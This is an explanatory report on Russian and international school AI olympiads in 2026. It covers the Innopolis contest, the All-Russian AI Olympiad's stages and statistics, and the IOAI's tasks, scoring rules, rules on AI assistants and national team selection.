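Some pupils had already practised this at a free summer school that Innopolis University and T1 ran on campus from 3 to 16 August 2026. It was their first for AI olympiads, and 100 pupils came. Applications closed on 9 July, two weeks after the announcement, according to CNews.

A placement test divided the pupils into three groups. Newslab.ru's *Университет Иннополис и ИТ-холдинг Т1 запускают бесплатную летнюю школу по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) gives the plan for each:

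| Group | Main subjects | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Introduction to data science, text processing, computer vision, machine learning | Sort news stories by topic, tone and time of publication |
| Basic | Classical machine learning, recommender systems, collecting data from the web, reinforcement learning | Collect and clean news data, then classify the texts and look for anomalies |
| Advanced | Algorithms, neural networks, computer vision without ready-made libraries, deep reinforcement learning | Build a "happiness index" from social media posts |

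The advanced project is close to what Vigerina described, because there is no correct formula for happiness that pupils could look up. They had to decide how much weight to give the tone of a post, a person's activity and their interests, and defend the result. The plan also included a team hackathon that combined language, vision and reinforcement learning in one task, and an AI olympiad at the end.

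This syllabus is the best public hint of what the March 2027 final may contain, but the school aimed to prepare pupils for AI contests generally, and several of its teachers sit on the jury of the regional stage of the national AI olympiad.

It may also have given its pupils a head start. There are no figures on how many of the 100 entered. If all of them did, they would make up about a tenth of the expected field, but they could easily take a larger share of the places in the final. A pupil who missed the two-week application window would have had to learn reinforcement learning alone or find someone to teach it, and few schools have such a teacher.

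### What each side offers and gains

In September the university offered contestants entry without exams, extra points in its grant competition and a payment of 50,000 to 75,000 roubles (roughly $600 to $900 at October's exchange rate) for those who enrol.

The December law has since cut the first of these benefits to 100 points in one subject at most for prize-winners in March 2027. That benefit and the winners' entry without exams both apply only if the AI profile has kept its place on the shorter Council list.

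The law doesn't affect the grant competition or the payments. The grant points could be worth more than the payments, but the organisers didn't give the number of points or the size of the grants. A pupil choosing between Innopolis and a university in Moscow would need both figures.

In return, the university gets an early look at possible students. Vigerina called the contest a good way to see whether they can think unconventionally and interpret results sensibly, which exam marks don't show well. The offers also favour pupils who choose Innopolis over its competitors, so part of the budget is best seen as recruitment spending.

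The release describes T1 as the university's partner in organising the olympiad, but gives no details of whether the company writes tasks, judges entries or provides funding. Alexander Gasnikov, the university's rector, cited T1's experience in organising national AI olympiads as a reason for working with it. Another company, VK, had already helped to write the tasks in 2024–25.

Dmitry Moroz, who manages T1's work with educational institutions and young talent, called the support an investment in the future and said that practical AI skills gained at school would speed up careers in IT. T1 presumably hopes to hire some of the students. At the summer school, where it met 100 of the country's keener young programmers, its experts lectured on neural networks in medicine, taught a class on Сфера, T1's software development platform, and held a workshop called "Talent as a start-up".

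### Does Russia need more AI specialists?

The organisers justify the contest partly by arguing that demand for AI staff is growing faster than Russia can train them. They cite the research firm J'son & Partners Consulting, which counted nearly 200,000 AI-related vacancies on Russian recruitment sites in 2025, 18% more than the roughly 170,000 in 2024.

The release doesn't explain how the firm counted. It may have counted a job more than once if the employer advertised it on several sites or posted it again when nobody suitable applied. "AI-related" could also cover anything from designing neural networks to writing advertisements with a chatbot. CNews's *ИИ меняет рынок труда* (2026) reports that Sberbank's economists found a fivefold rise in two years in the share of vacancies that call for generative AI skills, with marked growth in marketing, design and office administration. If the 200,000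 includes such jobs, many of them don't need someone who can train a model.

A rough comparison suggests that it does include them. Russian employers had about 505,000 open IT vacancies in 2025, down 29% from the year before, according to rb.ru's *Конкуренция в ИТ усилилась*. If all the AI vacancies were IT jobs, their share of IT vacancies would have risen from about 24% to 40% in one year, which is hard to believe of specialist posts. The two counts may come from different sites, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but a broad definition of "AI-related" is the simplest explanation.

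A shortage also depends on how many people can fill the vacancies, and here the evidence is against the organisers. The number of CVs that list AI skills has roughly tripled, according to the recruitment site hh.ru in CNews's *Спрос на ИИ-навыки растет* (2026), which is much faster growth than 18%. However, many of these applicants may mean only that they use a chatbot at work.

### Beginners in a shrinking IT market

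Whether employers want beginners matters more to a school pupil, and in 2026 the news on that was mostly bad. IT vacancies fell by 21% in the first half of the year, according to Коммерсантъ's *В IT-сфере сократилось число вакансий и замедлился рост зарплат* (2026). The number of IT CVs rose by 21% over the same period, and the recruitment site SuperJob attributed the change partly to falling interest in beginners, according to Infox.ru's *Российские компании массово перестают нанимать IT-шников* (2026). There were therefore about 50% more CVs per vacancy than a year earlier.

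AI is probably one of the causes. Коммерсантъ's *Искусственный интеллект реорганизовал естественный отбор* (2026) reports a study of the IT labour market from 2020 to 2025 by Vladimir Artemenko, an economist at the Russian forecasting centre ЦМАКП. He found that demand for rank-and-file programmers fell by 47% and for testers by 55%, and attributed much of the decline to automation and to language models that now write routine code. Alexei Zakharov, the head of SuperJob, said that junior programmers were affected most because they are easier to replace than senior ones, according to Lenta.ru's *В России резко упала потребность в одной категории работников* (2026).

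But AI can't be the whole explanation. Infox.ru also mentions high interest rates, tighter rules on accreditation and research projects moving elsewhere. Ilona Yuzhakova of the online marketplace Клумба told Коммерсантъ that the market was going through an ordinary cycle, in which many people retrained while staff were scarce and now there are too many of them. She says companies still take talented beginners, while graduates of short courses are struggling. An olympiad finalist with a degree would be one of the talented beginners.

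The outlook is better for the kind of skill the new format tests. Artemenko found that traditional industries had begun to hire data analysts and security experts while demand for programmers fell. On the job site Хабр Карьера, demand for AI specialists held up better than demand for designers or testers. Valentin Sokolov, IT director of the cloud platform RCloud by 3data, thinks it is too early to dismiss beginners, who often adapt to new demands more easily than experienced staff with outdated skills.

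Vacancies that mention AI skills offer pay 11% above the market average, according to hh.ru, yet Ведомости's *На работу с нейросетью* (2026) reports that companies looking for beginners with these skills don't pay extra for them. Both can be true, since the 11% may come from senior posts and well-paid professions where AI skills are common.

So the organisers have a reasonable case for teaching pupils to work with data and models as well as write code, but a weak case that today's contestants will fill a shortage. An eleventh-grader who enters a four-year degree in 2027 will look for a first full-time job in 2031, and a seventh-grader in about 2035. Vacancies from 2025 are a poor guide to either year, especially since language models have changed the market for programmers so much in the last two years.

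### AI assistants in the online rounds

The same language models are a problem for the contest itself, because pupils take the first two rounds at home. Neither the September release nor the university's English-language page, which describes the 2024–25 season, has a rule on AI assistants. The full regulations for this season may well contain one. It is unclear whether contestants could use an assistant in November, or how the organisers would detect prohibited use.

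The rules of the 2021 final allowed the internet but not help from a coach. They don't settle whether contestants could use a chatbot, which is a website that does much of what a coach would do.

If the organisers allow AI assistants, the online rounds will test how well pupils can direct an assistant and check its work. That is fairly close to how programmers now work, but it gives an advantage to pupils who can pay for a stronger model. If the organisers ban assistants, they will need a way to monitor hundreds of teenagers at home, and pupils who obey the ban may lose their places to those who don't.

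The March final is much easier to supervise because everyone is in the same building. A finalist who relied on an assistant online would probably do badly there, so the diplomas should be more reliable than the list of finalists. But the pupil who came 61st would still have lost a place in the final to that finalist. Anyone going on to the January round should ask the organisers for the rule in writing before using a chatbot.

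## The All-Russian AI Olympiad of 2026

The All-Russian AI Olympiad is much larger than the Innopolis Olympiad, and its latest season ended in November 2026. About 69,000 people applied, 60 reached the final and 11 Russian school pupils won medals, according to education ministry results reported in *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (Агентство «Москва», 2026).

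The ministry has run the olympiad since 2021 for pupils in grades 8 to 11, according to a brochure from the ministry (Минпросвещения России, 2024). It opened the contest to pupils abroad in 2025, when the olympiad gained international status, according to HSE University's *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open* (2025). Vocational college students could enter for the first time in 2026. Education minister Sergei Kravtsov said this would help universities and IT companies attract strong young practitioners, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Стартовал прием заявок на Всероссийскую олимпиаду по искусственному интеллекту* (2026).

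The ministry organised the 2026 olympiad with the State University of Education, Central University, VK and the nuclear university MEPhI, according to Борисова (2026) in *Петербуржцы в числе победителей и призеров олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту*. The theme was AI for the space sector, and the main partner was Roscosmos, the state space corporation.

The All-Russian AI Olympiad is separate from the AI profile of the state olympiad in informatics, which carries stronger admission rights. Агентство «Москва»'s *Собянин поздравил московского школьника с победой на олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026) mentions the state olympiad's AI profile. Some of the Innopolis summer school's teachers sit on the jury of a "regional stage", which is probably part of that profile, because the All-Russian AI Olympiad goes from two online stages straight to a national final.

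### The six qualifying tasks

Applications closed on 6 October. The qualifying stage had six tasks, including writing code, building an accurate predictive model and answering ten analytical questions about data tables, according to Учительская газета's *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026). Moscow's education department says the stage consisted of problems in mathematics, algorithms and data analysis, so some of the other tasks were probably mathematical.

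This made the stage harder for a beginner than the first Innopolis round of 2024–25, which required no model at all.

No sample of the table questions has turned up, but a made-up one shows why they can be difficult. Two ground stations try to contact satellites, and the table gives the number of successful attempts:

| Station | Calm weather | Storms | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 95 of 100 (95%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |
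| South | 360 of 400 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

North did better than South both in calm weather and in storms. Its total in the last column is much lower than South's only because most of its attempts were in storms. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A pupil can calculate any of these percentages with a line of code, but it is harder to know which of them to compare when judging the stations' reliability.

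### The main stage

The main stage began in October on All Cups, VK's online contest platform. Contestants had to develop machine learning solutions on their own, test them and judge the quality of the results, according to Санкт-Петербургские ведомости's *Начался основной этап Всероссийской олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). Specialists from Central University wrote the tasks with colleagues from three other universities, using data from Roscosmos.

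Testing a model properly can be harder than building it, especially with measurements taken over time. Suppose (again, this is not one of the real tasks) that the training data give the temperature of a satellite's battery for every minute from January to June, and contestants must predict it for July. One pupil tests a model on random minutes set aside from the training data. The readings from just before and after each of those minutes are still in the training data, so the model can average the two and be wrong by only a tenth of a degree. For July it has no adjacent readings to average, and it might be wrong by five degrees.

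A pupil who sets aside all of June gets a much more realistic estimate. The first pupil may keep choosing the wrong model for days, because the random check favours models that copy well over those that predict well.

### The final at MEPhI

The final took place in Moscow between 16 and 21 November. MEPhI hosted two individual rounds of six hours each, according to the education ministry.

Reports differ on whether there was also a team round. In October, Санкт-Петербургские ведомости wrote that the final would include team tasks. Afterwards, Moscow's education department said in Агентство «Москва»'s *Московские школьники завоевали два «серебра» на Всероссийской олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026) that finalists had done both individual and team tasks. The ministry's results mention only the two individual rounds. There may have been a team task that didn't count towards the medals, or the department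 may have repeated the October plan. Either way, the medals probably depended on individual work, since the ministry awarded them to individuals.

Of the eleven Russian medallists, three were winners (from Penza region, St Petersburg and Ivanovo region) and eight were prize-winners. Kirill Ivakhin, an eleventh-grader from Penza region, came first overall and won a trip to the Baikonur cosmodrome.

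Half of the finalists came from four places: Moscow (14), St Petersburg (6), Moscow region (5) and Tatarstan (5). The medals were more widely spread. Moscow won two, both for second-degree prize-winners, while St Petersburg won three with fewer than half as many finalists. Tatarstan won one or two. With so few medals, a single good or bad day could change any of these comparisons, so they are weak evidence of which region teaches AI best.

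Only two finalists were girls. One of them, Maria Gordeeva, won one of Moscow's two medals.

The final had ten places for foreign pupils, who were ranked separately. A pupil from Armenia won the foreign ranking, ahead of one from Belarus and one from Kazakhstan. PAN.am's *Школьник из Гюмри победил на Всероссийской олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reports that he beat participants from Russia, but also that he competed in an "international track" against pupils from Kazakhstan, Cyprus and Belarus. No published scores show how he would have placed among the Russians.

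### From 69,000 applications to 11 medals

The table gives the share of people who passed each stage. The second row comes from Kravtsov, who spoke at the opening of the final, as Платонова (2026) reports in *Стартовал финальный этап олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту*.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous row | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | about 69,000 | – | 100% |
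| Took part in the qualifying stage | over 36,000 | 52% | 52% |
| Entered the main stage | 3,540 | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Reached the final | 60 | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| Won a medal (Russian school pupils) | 11 | 18% | 0.016% |

The 11 medals were open only to the 50 or so Russian finalists, so their chance of a medal was about 22%.

Almost half of the applicants dropped out before attempting the first tasks. For those who stayed, the hardest step was advancing from the main stage to the final, which only one contestant in 59 did.

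About 9% of college students passed the qualifying stage, compared with 4.8% of school pupils. College students submitted more than 6,600 of the roughly 68,000 applications counted by mid-October, according to Учительская газета's *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026), and 593 of them went through.

One explanation is that the college students were older and more committed, and another is that they had a lower pass mark. The final supports the second. College students made up 17% of main-stage participants, so if they were as strong as the others, about eight of the 50 Russian finalists should have been from colleges, but Платонова describes them all as school pupils. However, journalists often use "school pupils" loosely, and the organisers have not published separate pass marks.

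### Why the figures disagree

The ministry reported 69,000 applications from 63 countries, while Moscow's education department reported more than 36,000 participants from Russia and 47 other countries. Both can be right, because the ministry counted everyone who applied and the department apparently counted those who went on to attempt the tasks. Kravtsov gave both kinds of figure in his speech, with over 67,000 people registered and over 36,000 taking part.

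News reports often missed this distinction. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said at the award ceremony that only 60 "out of almost 70,000" had reached the final. Вести.ru's *Чернышенко: почти 70 тыс человек стали участниками Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (2026), citing РИА Новости, reported this as almost 70,000 participants, as did Ведомости's *Чернышенко: в олимпиаде по ИИ приняли участие почти 70 000 школьников* (2026). That is nearly twice the number of people who did any of the tasks.

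Chernyshenko also said that fewer than one in a thousand had reached the final. This is true of applicants (about one in 1,150), but about one in 600 participants in the qualifying stage reached the final.

The number of countries also fell at each stage. People from 63 countries applied, and people in 48, including Russia, attempted the tasks. The main stage had contestants from 29 countries, or 30 if that count excludes Russia. Finalists came from only five. Either 48 or 5 is a reasonable measure of how international the contest was, but 63 mostly reflects how far the advertising reached.

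Some smaller differences remain:

- **67,000 or 69,000 applications.** Kravtsov's figure is for pupils from Russian regions, so the ministry's higher one may include applicants from abroad. In that case there were perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 foreign applicants for ten places in the final, and their chances were several times better than those of Russians.
- **62 or 63 countries.** Kravtsov gave 62 and the ministry's results give 63. One count may leave out Russia.
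- **60 or 61 finalists.** The ministry has 60 finalists, 14 of them from Moscow. The Moscow department has 61, with 15 from Moscow. The two counts therefore seem to differ by one Moscow pupil, who may have joined late or withdrawn.

The Innopolis contest had 900 entrants. The national olympiad was about 77 times as large by applications, 40 times as large by people who attempted the tasks, and the same size by finalists. The fairer ratio is 77 if the Innopolis organisers counted registrations, or 40 if they counted pupils who submitted work.

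### What the diploma gives

The ministry promises winners and prize-winners 100 points in the informatics exam and the admission benefits that come with that score. The December law should cover this season, so the eight prize-winners can get at most the 100 points, while the three winners can still enter without exams at universities that allow it.

Siberian Federal University still offered prize-winners entry without exams in 2026. A second-degree diploma from November 2026 is worth less there than one from the year before, even though the contest had a record number of applicants.

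Ninth-graders were the largest group of school applicants, with nearly 18,000 applications. Under the science ministry's draft rule on grades, any medallist among them would need another medal in grade 10 or 11 to get the exam points.

The olympiad's level on the Council list is unconfirmed. Siberian Federal University includes the contest in its table of listed olympiads, so it was on the list in at least one recent year. The ministry's promise of 100 points suggests that it is also on the shorter 2026/27 list. A medallist should check the olympiad's level in the 2026/27 order before choosing a university.

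Five other Moscow finalists received special-category diplomas from the olympiad's partners. These are separate from the winners' and prize-winners' diplomas, and the ministry's promise of exam points does not cover them.

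## The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, August 2026

Innopolis University was already calling its AI contest IOAI in 2020, nearly four years before the worldwide contest with the same abbreviation began. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence first took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, according to its regulations (IOAI, 2025). An "IOAI" diploma from before then almost certainly comes from Innopolis.

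### Three contests with similar names

A third contest, the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), took place in Ljubljana, Slovenia, on 23–27 February 2026. It had 95 participants from 24 countries, according to UOI's *IAIO 2026*, a report on the Ukrainian team.

The name of UNESCO on a certificate doesn't help to tell the IOAI and the IAIO apart. UNESCO was patron of the IOAI in 2026, while the IAIO's president, John Shawe-Taylor, directs IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices. The organiser and the way pupils enter are better guides:

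| | Innopolis AI contest | IOAI | IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Innopolis University, with T1 as partner in 2026–27 | LERAI, a Bulgarian foundation, with a different host each year | An organisation headed by Shawe-Taylor |
| How pupils enter | They register themselves | An accredited body in their country selects them | Apparently through a national team |
| Teams | Individual entry, with a team round in some seasons | Up to four pupils, and in some years two teams per country | Four pupils from Ukraine |

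The IAIO's 95 participants averaged almost exactly four per country, so Ukraine's team was probably the usual size. Its members received individual scores and medals, as IOAI contestants do.

### The week in Astana

Astana, Kazakhstan, hosted the third IOAI on 2–7 August 2026. The event was originally planned for Abu Dhabi, according to MBZUAI's *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI*, and Safin's *IOAI 2026* says the Kazakh organisers had only four months to prepare.

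The usual attendance figure of 465 pupils from 105 countries comes from *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), a release by AI Alliance, a Russian industry group that helped to train the national team. According to the release, 465 is the number of pupils the Russians competed against. Adding Russia's eight makes 473, the total in *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by TÜBİTAK, Turkey's state research council. The country counts still differ, since adding Russia gives 106 and TÜBİTAK reports 108.

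The team contest used robots from the company Galbot. According to the schedule in IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), every team would program simulated robots on 3 August, and the best ten would practise on real ones for a final on 7 August. Special awards went to New Zealand for the best demonstration, Hong Kong for robot design and Brazil for its use of AI, but no record of an overall winner was found. The format changes every year. In 2024, teams used AI tools to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star.

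### The individual tasks

Individual contests took place on 4 and 6 August, with three tasks and six hours each time. AI Alliance describes the tasks briefly:

- **First contest:** work with audio, control robots in a virtual environment, and search for words by meaning.
- **Second contest:** fool a computer vision model, detect text written by language models, and generate versions of the olympiad's logo.

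Fooling a vision model means changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gives a wrong answer. A simplified example shows why this is possible. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a model multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", and this picture's total is 0.5. An attacker changes every pixel by just 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the model no longer classifies the picture as a cat. Real vision models are more complicated, but an attacker can use derivatives to find whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

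The 2026 syllabus from IOAI (2025) marks each topic as theory, practice or both. Contestants have to understand and use gradient descent, which improves a model through many small changes. They only need to know how to use diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise.

Reinforcement learning isn't on the syllabus, which excludes any topic it doesn't list. But the organisers included it among preparation topics at their June meeting, so the exclusion may not have been strict. Contestants could also have handled the robot task without it, perhaps by fitting a model to recorded examples of good control. A pupil preparing for both Innopolis in March 2027 and a contest like the IOAI would have to study rather different topics, because the Innopolis organisers promise reinforcement learning, while the IOAI expects more work with sound, images and large pretrained models.

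### A published task, step by step

*An IOAI solution repository*, an unofficial collection, covers an earlier task called "Concepts". The task probably dates from 2025, since contestants could use Qwen3, a language model released that year. They had to write a program that gives hints about a target word to another program, the guesser:

1. The contestant's program produces four sequences of up to ten hints.
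2. The guesser reads the hints and names its ten best guesses.
3. The contestant scores more if the guesser is more confident of the target word.

Contestants could use pretrained language models with fewer than a billion parameters. The starter solution asked such a model for hints. With clearer instructions and a newer model, this approach earned about 16 to 18 points. A solution credited to Greece earned 67 points, starting from the premise that even the best models of this size are very bad at the task.

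One way to avoid this weakness is to have a program search for hints instead of asking a model to write them. In this made-up example, the target is "penguin" and the guesser considers only three words. Each number measures how well a hint fits a word.

| Hint | Eagle | Penguin | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| bird | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the guesser divides its confidence in proportion to these numbers, "animal" gives penguin only 33%, because it fits all three words equally well. "Bird" gives penguin 41%, but eagle gets 53%. With two hints, the guesser multiplies the two numbers for each word. "Bird" and "cold" together give 0.18 for eagle, 0.56 for penguin and 0.06 for seal, so penguin's share is 0.56 / 0.80, or 70%.

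A program can start with the single hint that helps most, then try every possible second hint alongside it, keep the best, and repeat until all the places are filled. With 1,000 possible hints and ten places, a computer can easily run the roughly 10,000 trials this takes. However, the contestant has to estimate the numbers in the table, and the real guesser may connect words differently. Greece's solution may have worked in another way.

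### Scoring and medals

Tasks have different metrics, so the organisers put the results on a common scale before adding them up. The 2026 formula is unconfirmed, but the contest rules from IOAI (2025) give this one:

Score = (result − baseline) / (top − baseline) × 100

The baseline is the result of a simple starter solution. The top is the best contestant's result or 90% of the scientific committee's result, whichever is higher.

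This means that a contestant's score can depend on another contestant's result. Suppose the metric is F1, the baseline is 0.50 and the committee's solution reaches 0.90, so the top is at least 0.81. Anna gets 0.70 and Boris 0.60. If nobody beats 0.81, Anna scores 64.5 and Boris 32.3, about 32 points apart. If a third contestant gets 0.95, their scores fall to 44.4 and 22.2, and the gap shrinks to 22. If Boris leads by 25 points on the other tasks, Anna finishes ahead of him in the first case and behind him in the second.

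Under the 2025 rules, at least a twelfth of contestants receive gold, at least a quarter receive gold or silver, and at least half receive some medal. With 473 contestants, that would mean about 240 medals, about 40 of them gold. The true numbers may be slightly lower, because newcomer countries can enter GAITE, an easier version with hints and its own awards.

### The rule on AI assistants

The 2025 contestants could use one AI assistant, GPT-4o-mini, and send it no more than 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) at a time. The rules banned all other chatbots and coding assistants. The organisers supplied the computers, restricted internet access to a few websites and recorded the screens.

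Three months earlier, the organizers had planned to offer the larger GPT-4o. They excluded DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models as too powerful for the contest's educational aims, according to IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025). They also removed access to the code-sharing site GitHub, partly so that contestants couldn't bring in code they had prepared during the at-home practice round.

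Which assistant the organisers allowed in 2026 is unconfirmed. If they again allowed only a small model, the gap between it and the best available model was much larger than in 2025. They could enforce that limit because all contestants worked in a supervised hall, whereas Innopolis pupils take their first two rounds at home.

The organisers also opened a separate track for AI systems in 2026. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, the systems had six hours to complete three tasks on each of the two contest days, with no human help after the start. Each system could submit up to 50 attempts per task, and the organisers ranked the systems separately from the pupils. The timetable from IOAI (2026) listed the results for September, but none could be found by early December. The results would give a good indication of how much an unrestricted assistant could do for a contestant.

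### Russia's medals and the country ranking

Russia's eight contestants won seven golds and one bronze. Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from St Petersburg, had the highest individual score. Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan came second and Shao Zixi of China third.

AI Alliance ranks Russia first, China second and Poland third. This ranking is almost certainly unofficial. The 2025 rules provide trophies for the top three individuals and the top three teams in the robot-style team contest, but nothing for the country with the most medals. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* calls the medal standings "unofficial". CNews attributes its report of Russia's win and the top three countries to Central University, which coached the Russian team.

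That source has a stake in the result, but Russia's first place is still believable. No country seems to have had more than eight contestants, so another country would have needed at least seven golds to match Russia, and Kazakhstan came sixth with only two. The order of China and Poland is harder to judge because no medal counts for them were found.

The ranking method matters more for lower places. In a 2025 medal table posted on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, Japan and Hong Kong share eighth place with one gold, one silver and two bronzes each. Japan had four contestants, who all won medals, and Hong Kong had eight. A ranking by medals per contestant would put Japan well ahead of Hong Kong.

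AI Alliance also counts this as the Russian national team's third win in three years. IOAI's list of 2024 participants includes "team Letovo" but not Russia. Letovo is a school in Moscow, so Russian pupils probably competed under its name that year.

### How Russia chose its team

Russia selected its eight contestants through the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, held on 2–8 May 2026. The online stages had 164 candidates from 17 countries, according to AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026). Sixty pupils from 23 Russian cities qualified for a camp on the campus of SberUniversity, Sberbank's corporate university. They spent more than 30 hours in contest rounds, solved 12 problems and heard 13 lectures. The organisers then chose eight of them for two more months of training.

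It is unclear how many of the 164 were Russian, so the chance of reaching the camp can't be calculated. Even 164 is tiny compared with the tens of thousands who enter the All-Russian AI Olympiad. Most candidates had probably already done well at such contests.

An Innopolis Open diploma doesn't appear to have played any part in selecting the team. Pupils qualified for the camp through a three-day round, and no source mentions a diploma that let anyone skip it. AI Alliance says the medallists had won the All-Russian AI Olympiad, the Asia-Pacific olympiad, a contest called AI Challenge and "other prestigious" competitions. Innopolis could be among the others, but AI Alliance was advertising the team's record and would probably have named it if it had mattered. The eight came from St Petersburg, Novosibirsk, Moscow, Sochi, Volgograd and Izhevsk, and none were from Tatarstan.

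Innopolis could still have helped some of the 60 as practice. The March final came about seven weeks before the camp and would have been good preparation if pupils had to train models in it.

### Two meanings of "international"

Innopolis calls its contest international because pupils abroad can register, whereas the IOAI is international because countries send teams. Judging how international each contest is therefore requires different evidence.

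How international an open contest is depends on how many foreigners enter and how far they get. A contest could accept pupils from every country and still have only Russians in its final. Without those figures for Innopolis, its title shows only who was allowed to take part.

The number of countries is a much better measure when each sends a national team, because no single country can supply most of the contestants. It can still mislead. The organisers divide their 131 accredited countries and territories by the 193 members of the United Nations to get 68%, but places such as Hong Kong and Puerto Rico are not UN members. Having a team also doesn't prove that AI education is widespread in a country, because the team may consist of four pupils from one good school.

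The two systems exclude different people. A pupil whose country has no accredited organisation can enter Innopolis but not the IOAI. Russia's ninth-best candidate cannot compete at the IOAI, even if they are good enough to win a medal in Astana, whereas an open contest could admit both the eighth and the ninth.

Pupils register individually for the Northern Eurasia olympiad and foreigners compete online, according to Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*, but countries can also apply to take part. The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China* reports that Kyrgyzstan used the 2025 contest to choose its IOAI team. The IOAI allows this if contestants declare beforehand which country they would represent.
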